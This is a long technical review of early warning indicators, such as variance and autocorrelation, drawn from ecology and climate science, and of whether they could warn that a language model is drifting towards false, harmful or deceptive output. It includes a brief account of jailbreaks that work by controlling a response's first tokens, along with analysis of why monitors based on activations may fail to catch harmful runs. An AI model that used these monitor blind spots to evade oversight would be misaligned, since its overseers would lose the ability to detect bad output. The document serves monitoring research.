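Ten hives can give only rough estimates, but nothing here suggests that variance or autocorrelation helped predict which hives would fail. Both often rose in the hives that failed, but similar trends appeared in the healthy ones. If Proverbio and colleagues had studied only the failed hives, the indicators would have looked successful. The measurement was part of the problem, because the temperature in several hives held steady while the colony shrank.

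The simple average did better than either classic indicator, but it was still a poor alarm. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms on the 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten hives. With daily averages, it went off in all five healthy hives but only in three of the five that collapsed. Proverbio and colleagues still think that an unreliable alarm a month ahead could be useful if it prompts a beekeeper to take preventive action.

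### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a conviction that had relied on a mathematics instructor's testimony. He had calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. This differs from the chance that a person who matches is innocent, because in a large enough population several innocent people may fit the description, and a search will find them.

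*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* applies this reasoning to historical collapses. A stable system is very unlikely to collapse by chance in any given year, but anyone who searches the records for collapses will find the cases where it happened.

Boettiger and Hastings demonstrated the problem with a simulated population whose members are born and die at random. When there are n individuals,

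birth rate = 500n²/(n² + 200²), and death rate = 0.5n + 180.

The birth and death rates are equal at about 504 individuals, where the population is stable, and at about 250. Below 250, deaths exceed births and the population declines towards extinction. The formulas for the two rates never change during a run, so nothing is moving the population towards a bifurcation.

They ran each simulation for 50,000 time units and recorded the population every 50. By chance, 266 populations collapsed. The paper gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. From each of the 266, they took 500 consecutive measurements ending just before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window 250 measurements long and summarised each trend with Kendall's tau. They did the same for a random sample of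 all the runs.

Strongly positive values of tau were more common among the populations that collapsed, even though the same unchanging process produced both groups. A second model, with two stable population sizes, showed a similar bias. A researcher with only the 266 histories could easily have concluded that deteriorating conditions caused the collapses and that the indicators had given warning.

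Boettiger and Hastings argue that a collapse was still unlikely when the forecast was made, so the fact that these populations did collapse does not make the alarms correct. A population that has wandered partway towards the threshold is pulled strongly back and will more often return than continue. Cutting each record off before the final excursion would remove the bias, but that requires knowing the stable population size, which changes if conditions really are deteriorating.

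The researchers got better results with a stricter test, which fitted each of the 266 series with a model of a system approaching a saddle-node bifurcation and estimated the speed of approach. None of the estimated speeds differed from zero, so the test produced no false alarms, although the researchers caution that it isn't immune to the bias. The surest protection is to repeat an experiment many times and analyse every run, whatever its outcome. Ecologists can rarely do this with lakes, but researchers can run the same prompt through a language model thousands of times and keep all the responses.

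### Detectors trained on simulated shifts

Researchers can train a neural network to recognise what comes before a shift, instead of choosing a statistic in advance. This takes thousands of examples, which few real systems provide, so Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, generated them from random equations. Each simulated system was approaching one of three kinds of bifurcation or none. The network learned to identify which of these four groups a system belonged to, using data from before any bifurcation. This is possible because very different systems behave alike near the same kind of bifurcation.

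The network was tested on 268 series from three models and three real data sets, none of them used in training. In six of eight comparisons, it clearly beat variance and autocorrelation at detecting shifts without false alarms. In records of ancient climate shifts, it only matched autocorrelation. In a model of an epidemic, all three methods found almost no signal in the number of infected people, but the network found a clear one in the share of people in favour of vaccination.

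Bury and colleagues chose the real data sets because earlier researchers had already reported slowing down in them. The data sets are therefore a reasonable test of whether the network can recognise slowing down, but a poor guide to how well it performs on records chosen without that knowledge.

In the lake study, O'Brien and colleagues applied another trained network, EWSNet, without tuning it to individual lakes. One version raised an alarm on an estimated 92% of the monthly series leading up to a transition, but also on 80% of the others. Rescaling the training data, a routine choice, cut those rates to 12% and 23%, so the network raised alarms less often before a transition than otherwise.

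Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a similar network to detect flickering. They used 2,000 simulated series in which a system jumped between states as it neared a threshold, and 2,000 in which conditions stayed fixed and the system remained in one state. They then tested the network on six systems it had not been trained on, with runs designed to make variance a misleading signal. In the flickering runs, the noise stayed constant while the system moved towards its threshold and jumped between states. In the other runs, conditions stayed fixed while the noise grew and then faded during the middle third, which raised the variance even though the system never switched states.

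Each system had 300 runs of each kind. Variance had an AUROC near 0.5 in most of the six systems, so it could not distinguish jumps between basins from stronger noise. The network did much better in all six. So, at least in simulations, the detailed shape of a series contains evidence of flickering that its variance does not capture.

There is less evidence from real records. The network detected flickering in the body temperatures of two dormice about to hibernate, and in an Ethiopian sediment record of the abrupt drying that ended the African Humid Period. It missed the flickering in two other dormouse records, possibly because the spacing of their temperature spikes differed from anything in training. All five records led up to a real transition, so they can't show how often the network would raise a false alarm on real data. The network also needs long inputs. It was trained on series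 of 5,000 to 10,000 points, and Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues stretched the real records to a standard length by interpolation, which adds no new information.

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, judge that learned detectors can give longer warnings than the classic indicators but are still prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data. They consider a representative set of harmless examples crucial for any detector used in practice, where acting on a false alarm may be expensive.

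### When the indicators have skill

The speed at which conditions change accounts for some of the failures. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, measured its effect by simulating a system on its way to a saddle-node bifurcation. They varied the ratio

ε = (time the system takes to respond)/(time over which conditions change).

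A small ε means that the system settles quickly while conditions change slowly. For each setting, the researchers simulated 5,000 approaches to the threshold and 5,000 runs with fixed conditions, then calculated how well trends in the indicators separated the two. Even with the best window length, variance and autocorrelation worked only when ε was below about 0.1. With a poorly chosen length, that limit could fall below 0.01.

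Few parts of the climate meet this condition. Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate ε, the ratio of a system's recovery time to the time over which conditions change, for six climate systems. If conditions change over 50 years, they put ε at 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. Only one of the six ranges reaches as low as 0.1. If a limit of 0.1 also applied to a language model that drifted towards a false answer over 200 tokens, the effects of random disturbances would have to fade within about 20 tokens.

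Measuring many places at once can partly make up for a short record. In a version of the model with ten linked locations, the variance across locations at a single moment had some predictive skill even when ε was close to 1. This worked only if the links were weak, because strongly linked locations fluctuated together and no longer served as separate samples. The spatial indicators also raised fewer false alarms when the system was moving away from its threshold, especially at large ε.

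Du Plessis and colleagues list several requirements for the standard methods besides speed. The theory assumes that the system loses stability gradually and that the noise is weak and simple. The data must be frequent and accurate enough to estimate recovery rates. Conditions must also keep changing in a consistent way, and the system must be close enough to its threshold for the simple equations to apply. The researchers note that there is often no clear way to check whether a given system meets these requirements.

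They also argue that a forecast needs a deadline, because nobody can test a warning that a shift will happen at some unspecified time. Their method uses the recovery rate k. In the saddle-node model k is 2√m, so k² is 4m, and if m falls steadily, k² falls along a straight line that one can extend to zero. If k² has dropped from 4 to 3 over 10 time units, at that pace it will reach zero in another 30, so the method predicts a shift within the next 40 units but not within the next 20. The extrapolation can fail if conditions reverse, if a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover, or if a smaller shift comes first. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) instead uses a network that predicts when a shift will occur and can handle irregularly spaced measurements.

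How cautious such a forecast should be depends on what people will do with it. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if a precaution had no downsides, everyone could take it and no warning would be needed. When a precaution has substantial downsides, people setting the alarm threshold have to weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed shift. The best threshold for one decision-maker may therefore be wrong for another who uses the same data.

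## What kind of shift takes place when a language model changes course?

Variance and autocorrelation rise before a shift when a system gradually loses stability. Whether they could warn of a shift in a language model therefore depends on what happens inside the model when its output changes course. Researchers have proposed three accounts: the model's state drifts across a boundary, a few sampled tokens determine what kind of text it will write, or it switches at random between modes of operation. Their papers rarely discuss early warning indicators, so each account's implications for slowing down or flickering have to be derived from its equations.

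### Drifting across a boundary

The physicists Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, began with a single attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. The head takes a weighted average of the vectors of all the tokens so far. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with that average. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.)

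The weights always sum to one, so each new good token leaves less weight for the prompt, and the average moves towards the good tokens. Normally this favours more good tokens. But if a bad token's vector is long enough, its dot product with a good token can exceed the good token's dot product with itself, and a run of good output then leads to bad output.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, apply this idea to phrases in real models. They average the late-layer activations of every token in the conversation so far, which gives a vector C. Phrases that exemplify desirable output, such as "The Earth is round", give the basin centre B in the same way, and phrases such as "The Earth is flat" give the undesirable centre D. They then calculate

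x = C · (D − B).

A negative x favours desirable output, and a positive x favours undesirable output. If x starts out negative but B·D is larger than B·B, the desirable output lasts for about

n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] · exp(B · (C − B))

steps before it tips, where a step is a token or a phrase. If B·D is smaller than B·B, desirable output sustains itself and never tips.

Suppose C·B = 0.9, C·D = 0.2, B·B = 1.0 and B·D = 1.2. The numerator is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and the denominator is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the ratio is 3.5. Multiplying by exp(0.9 − 1.0), or 0.905, gives an n* of about 3.2. Steps are whole numbers, so this rounds up to 4, and the model produces four desirable outputs and then an undesirable one.

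*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* gives the attention weights needed to follow x. In the single-head version, the prompt's weight is proportional to exp(B·C), and each desirable output's weight is proportional to exp(B·B).

| Desirable outputs so far | x | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | desirable |
| 1 | −0.23 | desirable |
| 2 | −0.08 | desirable |
| 3 | −0.01 | desirable |
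| 4 | 0.03 | undesirable |

The shift involves no loss of stability, because x has no resting point on the desirable side. Further desirable output always moves x towards B·(D − B), which is 0.2 in this example. In the 2025 paper, Johnson and Huo describe the tipping point as "hard-wired" from the moment the response begins, even if it is very far off.

The tip also occurs under deterministic decoding, in which the model always writes the highest-scoring token. Slow recovery then has no random noise to amplify, and the only fluctuations come from the varied content of the words. In the example, x moves by 0.47, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.04 in successive steps, so its variance over a short window would fall as the tip approached. The warning sign is how close x is to zero. Johnson and Huo therefore propose recalculating x at every turn, but that requires example phrases for B and D. A monitor built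 this way would lose the main advantage of variance and autocorrelation, which is that they need no examples of the failure.

Autocorrelation might even mislead, because it could rise throughout a harmless response. In the single-head picture, a stray sentence's influence is its share of the attention weights, and that share roughly halves each time the text doubles in length. Disturbances therefore fade more slowly in longer texts, whether or not the model is about to tip.

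Sampling at ordinary temperatures adds noise to x, and Johnson and Huo approximate the result as

x(n+1) = x(n) + λx(n)[1 − ρx(n)] + noise,

where λ sets the strength of the push towards D and ρ, which is positive, limits it. Without noise, x can rest only at 0 or at 1/ρ. Neither point is on the desirable side, so this equation can't describe a good state that gradually weakens.

It can describe a model that starts to alternate between good and bad output. Near 1/ρ, each step multiplies a small deviation by (1 − λ). As λ rises from 1.5 to 1.9, the variance grows from 1.3 to 5.3 times the noise variance, while the lag-1 autocorrelation falls from −0.5 to −0.9. A test that requires both indicators to rise would therefore miss this change.

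Johnson and Huo looked for such patterns in text by raising the temperature from one run to the next. Asked whether the Earth is flat, Pythia-12B first repeated itself, then switched intermittently between groups of similar sentences, and finally wrote with no clear pattern. Llama-3.1-70B returned to repetition at temperatures of about 0.3 to 0.4 before its output became noisy. The intermittent switching resembles flickering, but the experiment does not show that it precedes a tipping point within a response.

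### How well the tipping formula predicts

The main test covered seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters and three prompts: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" Johnson and Huo used the formula to predict whether each model would tip immediately or after some desirable output. The predictions were correct for 19 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt.

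This is less impressive than it looks, because most of the tips were immediate. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports that on the six smaller models, always predicting an immediate tip gets 13 of 18 cases right, while the formula gets 16. A guesser who is right 72% of the time would match the formula about 9% of the time even if the cases were independent, which they are not, because the models share the same prompts and phrases. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* mentions both class imbalance and dependence between cases as caveats.

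The definitions also guarantee some of the agreement. The formula predicts an immediate tip if the activation average for the prompt plus one generated token has a larger dot product with D than with B. The same comparison, on the same text, then determines whether the test counts the model as having tipped immediately.

In a more independent check, Johnson and Huo had the AI model Claude label each generated sentence by its meaning, and human labels agreed with Claude's throughout. Sentences counted as undesirable if they were false, harmful, off-topic or degenerate, so rambling by a small model also counted as tipping. The geometric prediction of whether undesirable output would come first matched the labels in 16 of 18 cases. Both misses involved negation, where opposite statements can share most of their tokens, as "The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat" do.

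The prediction also depends on the choice of phrases, because each basin centre is the average of only six. When Johnson and Huo resampled those phrases, the range of plausible values for the difference between C·D and C·B often included zero, which left the predicted direction uncertain. They put more weight on the sign being the same in all six models for the Earth and vaccine prompts. The value of n* is more sensitive to small changes than the sign is. In the worked example, lowering B·D from 1.2 to 1.02 raises n* from about 3 to about 32.

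There is better evidence that the direction from B to D corresponds to something inside a model. On the Earth question, x in Pythia-12B was close to zero in the earliest layers, and briefly negative, then grew to 405 times its early-layer size. On the harmless question "What is the capital of France?" it grew only 25-fold. This growth happens across layers within one calculation, so it shows which layers to read x from but not how x changes as a response gets longer.

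Johnson and Huo simulated one full transformer layer with 50 sets of random weights to test whether the mechanism works outside an isolated attention head. The output always tipped, on average after about five steps instead of four. The simulated layer, built around chosen vectors for B and D, is still much simpler than a trained model. In their paper on the single-head mechanism, they compare the simplification to explaining modern aviation with a paper plane.

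Johnson and Huo's largest data set contains only text, from 207,443 chatbot turns in conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable strongly predicted whether the next chatbot turn would be undesirable, while the length of the conversation did not. Undesirable turns also clustered, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.09, compared with −0.07 after shuffling the turns within each conversation. The 0.09 is a single value for the whole record, so it shows that bad behaviour persists, but not that autocorrelation rises before it starts. Undesirable replies were also more likely right after an undesirable message from the user, so runs of such messages could produce clusters without any tipping.

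### Narrowing down to one kind of text

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) divides all the texts that a model might write into groups, such as "safe" and "harmful", or "right" and "wrong". At the beginning of a response several groups are possible, and by the end only one is. A critical window is a short span in which the range of possible texts narrows from a larger group to a smaller one.

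One can find the window in which the outcome becomes settled by cutting off the end of a finished response and having the model write many new endings. If the new endings are a mix of safe and harmful, the text before the cut had not yet settled the outcome, but if nearly all are harmful, it had. Repeating this at different cuts shows where the change happens.

Li and colleagues prove when this works using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a cut leaves the harmful texts within ε of a larger group, and leaves that group at least 1 − ε² from all other texts, the new endings will produce texts distributed like the larger group. The error is at most about 1.7ε if that group makes up at least half of all texts. The proof makes no assumption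 about the shape of the distributions.

They tested the idea by having Llama-3.1-8B fill in blanks such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship", where the answer is easy to locate. The probability of getting the same answer again rose sharply exactly where the response first distinguished one option from the other. They suggest that some jailbreaks work similarly. If safe answers always begin with a refusal, the first few tokens separate safe from harmful responses, and anyone who controls those tokens can determine which kind the model gives.

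This limits every kind of monitor, including those based on probes or variance. Before the window, the opening of a response that will turn harmful is nearly indistinguishable from the other openings the model might have written. The model computes its activations from that same text, so they can't be used to predict the outcome of a later random draw. If the distance between the harmful openings and all openings is ε, a monitor's alarm rate on harmful responses can exceed its alarm rate on all responses by at most ε. With an ε of 0.05, a monitor that raises an alarm on 10% of all responses before the window can catch no more than 15% of the harmful ones. A monitor could still detect that a prompt often leads to harmful text, but not which run will produce it.

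Some windows are longer than a few tokens. Li and colleagues also describe solving a maths problem as a random walk. A model in a strong mode steps towards the right answer with probability 0.5 + Δ, and a model in a weak mode does so with probability 0.5 − Δ. The length of the window is proportional to 1/Δ² and does not depend on the length of the response. If the two modes are equally likely at first, the odds typically reach 99 to 1 in favour of one mode after about 57 steps when Δ is 0.1, and after about 229 when Δ is 0.05. A monitor could gather evidence gradually within such a window.

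This account has no valley, so there is no recovery that could slow down. The probability of a harmful ending, given the text so far, can't have a predictable upward trend, because it would already include any rise that could be foreseen. Flickering between "probably safe" and "probably harmful" must also be rare. If the probability starts at 10%, the squares of its changes over the whole response add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average, so jumps of 0.5 or more can occur at most 0.36 times per response on average. Activations could still jump back and forth if the jumps didn't affect the outcome.

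Li and colleagues looked for windows in three models with about seven or eight billion parameters, on seven sets of maths and reasoning questions. They cut each response at a series of points and generated 100 new endings from each point. They counted a window wherever the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On the MATH benchmark, windows appeared in 42% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen-2.5-7B. This probability is bound to reach 100% because the original answer is the one the model eventually gave, so only the abruptness of the rise is informative.

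Responses with a window were less accurate on every benchmark, by 3 to 73 percentage points. Sudden commitment therefore often accompanies mistakes, though these mistakes were wrong answers to exam questions, not deception. The experiments measured only the models' answers, so they don't show what happened in the activations as the models reached those answers.

### Switching between regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, worked with activations directly. They recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps from eight models. They then fitted a switching linear dynamical system, which assumes that the model is always in one of a few hidden regimes. In regime z, the state h changes according to

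h(t+1) = h(t) + M_z h(t) + b_z + noise.

The matrix M_z and the vector b_z determine where the state tends to go and how quickly. The noise strength also depends on the regime. After each sentence, the system stays in its regime or moves to another with fixed probabilities. To make the fitting manageable, Carson and Reisizadeh reduced the part of h that drives these changes to 40 dimensions, which captured about half the variance. With four regimes, the system explained 68% of the variance in the next activation, compared with 51% for a single linear rule.

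They also tested it on changes of course that they caused deliberately. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B wrote chains of reasoning about 50 sentences long on twelve misinformation themes, and in some of the chains the researchers inserted misleading prompts at chosen points. After each sentence they asked the model whether the false claim was true, and calculated a belief score:

P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)].

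Scores mostly stayed near 0 or rose sharply towards 1. A system with three regimes (factual, transitional and misinformed) predicted whether the final score would exceed 0.5 with an accuracy of 88% for Llama and 85% for Gemma. It is unclear how much better this is than simpler methods, because the paper lists their accuracy as 62% to 78% in the text but 52% to 68% in the table. Carson and Reisizadeh report no lead time, so the result doesn't show how early the system would have given a warning. The misleading prompts also came from outside the model, which makes these shifts more like the effect of a sudden shock than of a gradual loss of stability.

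Within a regime, the fitted system recovers from disturbances at a constant rate, and its chance of leaving does not depend on how long it has been there. If the chance of leaving the factual regime is 5% per sentence, the average stay is 20 sentences, but the chance is still 5% after 19 sentences. Variance and autocorrelation should therefore settle at constant levels and give no sign that a switch is near.

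The indicators may change abruptly when the switch happens. Suppose the state recovers more slowly in the transitional regime, so that in one dimension the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With equal noise, the variance would eventually become about four times as large. A sliding window of ten sentences would blur this step into a gradual rise over at least ten sentences, which could easily be mistaken for critical slowing down. The alarm might still be useful if models usually spent several sentences in the transitional regime before accepting the false claim, but it would be detecting a switch that had already happened rather than an earlier loss of stability. Flickering between regimes is also possible if the fitted probabilities make quick returns likely.

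Carson and Reisizadeh compare the regimes to valleys from which random noise occasionally pushes the state over a hill. In a real system of that kind, the hill could shrink and recovery could slow down. The regimes they fitted have fixed dynamics, so the fit can't show whether this happens. They also discarded sentence-to-sentence changes below a minimum size when preparing the main data set, which removed some of the small fluctuations needed to test for slowing.

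### Telling the accounts apart

An abrupt shift can come from lost stability, a random disturbance, or conditions that change too fast. The critical-window and regime-switching accounts both rely on chance. The drift in Johnson and Huo's formula fits none of these causes, because the desirable output was never stable. So none of the accounts predicts the gradual loss of stability that variance and autocorrelation are best suited to detect. Such a loss could still occur. For example, an instruction's influence might weaken over a long conversation, which models with fixed regimes would miss.

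The most direct way to find out would be to measure how quickly the model recovers from a small disturbance. A researcher could copy a half-finished response, slightly disturb the activations in one copy, and let both continue with the same random draws. The recovery time is the number of tokens until the two sets of activations match again. The text must be generated separately for each copy, because forcing both to use the same words would remove the feedback from each generated token to the next. The researcher would repeat this at several points before a shift, and at the same positions in responses to the same prompt that never shifted. Generating new endings from each point would show how likely the bad outcome was.

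| Account | Recovery time before the shift | Probability of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lost stability | Grows more in responses that will shift | Rises faster and faster |
| Drift across a boundary | Grows with length in all responses | 0 or 1 from the start, if decoding is deterministic |
| Critical window | Same in responses that will and won't shift | Roughly level, then changes within the window |
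| Regime switching | Constant within each regime | Roughly level, then jumps at a switch |

The papers described here do not report this experiment. A first check with deterministic decoding takes less compute, and small models already tip under it, so sampling can't be the only cause. But Johnson and Huo expect chance to decide the outcome when x is close to zero, so drift and critical windows could be parts of the same process. The state would drift towards the boundary until one sampled token could send the response either way. Recording x at every cut in a resampling experiment would test this. If x approaches zero before the window both in responses that turn bad and in those that don't, x can be used to predict that the outcome is about to be decided, but not what it will be.

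## What do variance and autocorrelation look like in activations when nothing is wrong?

Activations at neighbouring tokens are similar even in ordinary text. How similar they are depends on the layer, the position in the text and the subject matter, so an alarm has to distinguish a dangerous change from this normal variation. The most detailed measurements come from models processing existing text, but two smaller studies recorded activations while models were generating text.

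### Why activations stay similar from token to token

Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute the similarity to hidden variables, such as the topic, that persist while the words change. Their measure is

c(τ) = average of h(T − τ) · h(T),

where h(T) is one layer's activation at the last token of a text and h(T − τ) is the activation τ tokens earlier. The average runs over many texts, after they subtract the mean activation at each position and rescale so that c(0) is 1.

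They tested the explanation on an artificial language whose hidden variables they knew. One symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and five rounds of this produce a 32-token sentence. Symbols from earlier rounds influence more tokens than those from the last hidden round, which influence only two each. In the fourth layer of a small transformer trained on these sentences, the autocorrelation fell in steps, at the distances where two tokens become too far apart to share a hidden symbol from a given round. It dropped about sevenfold between lags 3 and 4 and 13-fold between lags 7 and 8. The steps appeared one at a time during training, as the model learned the larger structures.

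The hidden variables of real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo substituted features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break an activation into components. Many of these features match recognisable concepts. Across five language models, features generally stayed active for longer in deeper layers. Removing one long-lasting feature lowered the autocorrelation by 3–13%, while removing an active but short-lived one lowered it by at most 0.7%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their explanation, because in the case they checked, the long-lasting features also made up about four times as much of the activation's squared length.

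Part of the autocorrelation does not fade with distance between tokens, because all the activations in a text share an offset, which is larger in deeper layers. Subtracting each text's average activation removes this offset, and the autocorrelation then stops growing about halfway through the network. A monitor that skips this subtraction could report high autocorrelation for almost any text.

### A baseline that moves

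Even at a fixed layer, the autocorrelation changes with position. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) compared activations from two models with artificial series whose statistical properties stayed constant. Autocorrelation was nearly the same at every position in the artificial series but varied in the real activations, which also spread over more dimensions as the text went on. The preceding 500 activations could explain up to 80% of the variance of the next one, whereas 500 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would explain only about 12%. An indicator can therefore drift over several hundred tokens of harmless text, so a fair test has to compare responses at the same position.

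Lubana and colleagues also split each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. The predictable part made up about three-quarters or more of the activation's length, but on its own it explained only 11–17% of the variance, compared with 64–66% for the new part. Raw variance therefore mostly reflects changes from token to token. If a drift towards deception occurs in the slower, predictable part, it could have little effect on the total variance.

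A change of topic moves the average activation. In 50 short stories with clearly separated events, Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable parts of activations were much more alike within an event than across events. Suppose that activations along some direction are uncorrelated within each topic, with a variance of 1, and that a new topic moves their average by 2. A window split evenly between the two topics then has a variance of 2 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.5. Both indicators rise smoothly and then fall as the window slides over the boundary, so the rise from an ordinary change of topic looks just like critical slowing down.

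Single tokens can distort the variance too. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that a few tokens, including the first in every text, have activations ten to a hundred times longer than the rest. Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second such token, often a digit. A single activation ten times the usual length roughly doubles the average squared length in a 100-token window. Cagnetta and Acevedo clip extreme values before calculating autocorrelation, and a monitor would need a similar rule.

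The baseline is equally misleading when layers are treated as time steps. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded Llama 3.1 8B reading ordinary text. The activations grew larger from layer to layer, and the correlation between successive layers started above 0.8 and increased. When the researchers changed an activation in an early layer, the following layers pulled it back towards its original value, but this did not happen when they changed it in a later layer. In a lake, larger values, higher correlation and weaker recovery would together suggest an approaching shift, but in this model they are part of normal processing.

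### Five kinds of output from GPT-2

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, asked whether time-series statistics differ between kinds of output. They had GPT-2-medium, a small, old model, write 256-token responses, and recorded 32 numbers from each of four layers, for 128 channels in all. They collected 15 responses in each of five conditions. In one, the model answered reasoning prompts at an ordinary temperature, and in another it was told to repeat a word or phrase. The other three used the reasoning prompts with a temperature of 2.5, with most of the attention heads removed from the last four layers, or with random noise added to those layers' weights.

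Their first measure was detrended fluctuation analysis, which estimates how long deviations persist. They turned each channel into a running total of its deviations from its mean, cut the total into windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, and measured how far the total strayed from a straight line within each window. If the typical distance grows with window length s as s^H, an exponent H of 0.5 means the original deviations are uncorrelated, and a higher value means they persist.

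The second measure is how much the synchrony between channels varies over a response. Ugail and Howard filtered each channel to keep only cycles lasting about 7 to 20 tokens, scored how well the channels' cycles lined up at each token, and took the standard deviation of that score. To get a combined index, they standardised the two measures, averaged them, and applied a penalty for exponents far from 0.7, a value typical of waking brains.

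| Condition | Exponent H | Variation in synchrony | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.58 |
| High temperature | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.19 |
| Attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| Noise in weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.19 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the index differed significantly only between reasoning and high-temperature output. The gap between reasoning and repetition was larger but not significant. This is puzzling because the published averages and standard errors imply a t-statistic of about 7.9 for it, while the paper reports 2.48.

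Deviations persisted to much the same degree whether the model was reasoning, repeating itself or choosing words almost at random. For an early warning system, this similarity matters more than the differences between the exponents. The persistence is also weaker than it looks, because with windows this short even uncorrelated numbers would give an exponent of about 0.57.

The study classified kinds of output and did not try to predict shifts. Each response got one score for all 256 tokens, and its condition was fixed before the first token, so there was no onset to predict. Ugail and Howard also rescaled every channel to a variance of 1 over the response, which removed any difference in overall variance between the conditions.

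### Sudden jumps in ordinary answers

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied how a small disturbance develops in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They gave the model harmless prompts, such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They then made tiny random changes to the vectors that represent each prompt and compared the resulting answers, using deterministic decoding.

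In about 90% of pairs, the two copies first wrote identical tokens, and the distance between their activations stayed small and sometimes shrank. Once their tokens differed, the distance jumped, and the answers soon had little in common. An abrupt change in activations is therefore normal when a model picks one acceptable wording over another.

The early shrinking resembles the recovery one would measure after a disturbance to detect critical slowing down. But Jaca and colleagues disturbed only the prompt and didn't compare answers that later went wrong with answers that didn't, so their experiment can't show whether recovery slows before a failure.

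One study found that distances measured at single tokens were so noisy that it smoothed them over windows of several tokens. The same divergence looked more gradual when whole sentences of the output were represented as vectors. The study attributes this to averaging over each sentence. A smooth rise in a heavily averaged score is therefore weak evidence that anything inside the model changed smoothly.

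### Assumptions that fail or need checking

Changes of topic violate the assumption that the mean and the noise stay steady unless a threshold is approaching. Several other assumptions behind the formulas for variance and autocorrelation are doubtful for language models.

One assumption behind early warning indicators is that an observer can sample often enough. Ugail and Howard note that brain recordings typically contain 250 to 1,000 measurements per second, but a model produces one activation per layer for each token, so only a longer response provides more data.

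Apart from rounding errors, deterministic decoding has no random disturbances that could reveal slow recovery. Sampling adds randomness, but the words that drive the activations are not independent disturbances. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) reports long-range correlations in written text from different languages and collections.

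Correlated disturbances can look like a loss of stability. Suppose that half of any deviation survives from one token to the next. If successive disturbances are independent, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.5. If the text moves to a passage where successive disturbances have a correlation of 0.5, the autocorrelation rises to 0.8 and the variance by two-thirds, although recovery is as fast as before. *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* (2025) warns that variance alone can't show whether the stability or the disturbances have changed, and that opposite changes in the two can cancel out. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, offer a partial remedy by estimating the recovery rate separately from the disturbances. They used this method to conclude that an abrupt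 change in Africa's past climate followed a loss of stability.

The formulas also assume that the next value depends only on the current one and a new disturbance, but a transformer can attend to any earlier token in its context. Jaca and colleagues tested how much this matters by limiting how many tokens the model could attend to. With very short spans, the two copies diverged almost at once. With intermediate spans, they never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of reach while the copies were still writing the same words. With long spans, they diverged after a delay. So a disturbance can stay hidden in earlier activations and take effect much later, even if the newest activation seems to have recovered. Jaca and colleagues compare the model to a delay system, whose next state depends on a stretch of its past.

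Finally, researchers have to choose what to measure. Gaperon's 32 layers of 4,096 numbers produce 131,072 series for every response. If each had a 5% chance of showing a significant trend by accident, about 6,550 would do so in a harmless response. They therefore need to choose a direction using one set of responses and test it on another. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that the right direction may also change during a response, because nothing forces a model to represent a variable in the same direction at every position.

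### How much evidence do 256 tokens contain?

If the correlation between two measurements shrinks by a factor r with every token between them, n tokens estimate an average only as precisely as

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent observations would. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, the 256 tokens in one of Ugail and Howard's responses are worth 256 × 0.1/1.9, or about 13 independent observations. Estimates of variance suffer a little less, because r² takes the place of r in the formula, which gives about 27.

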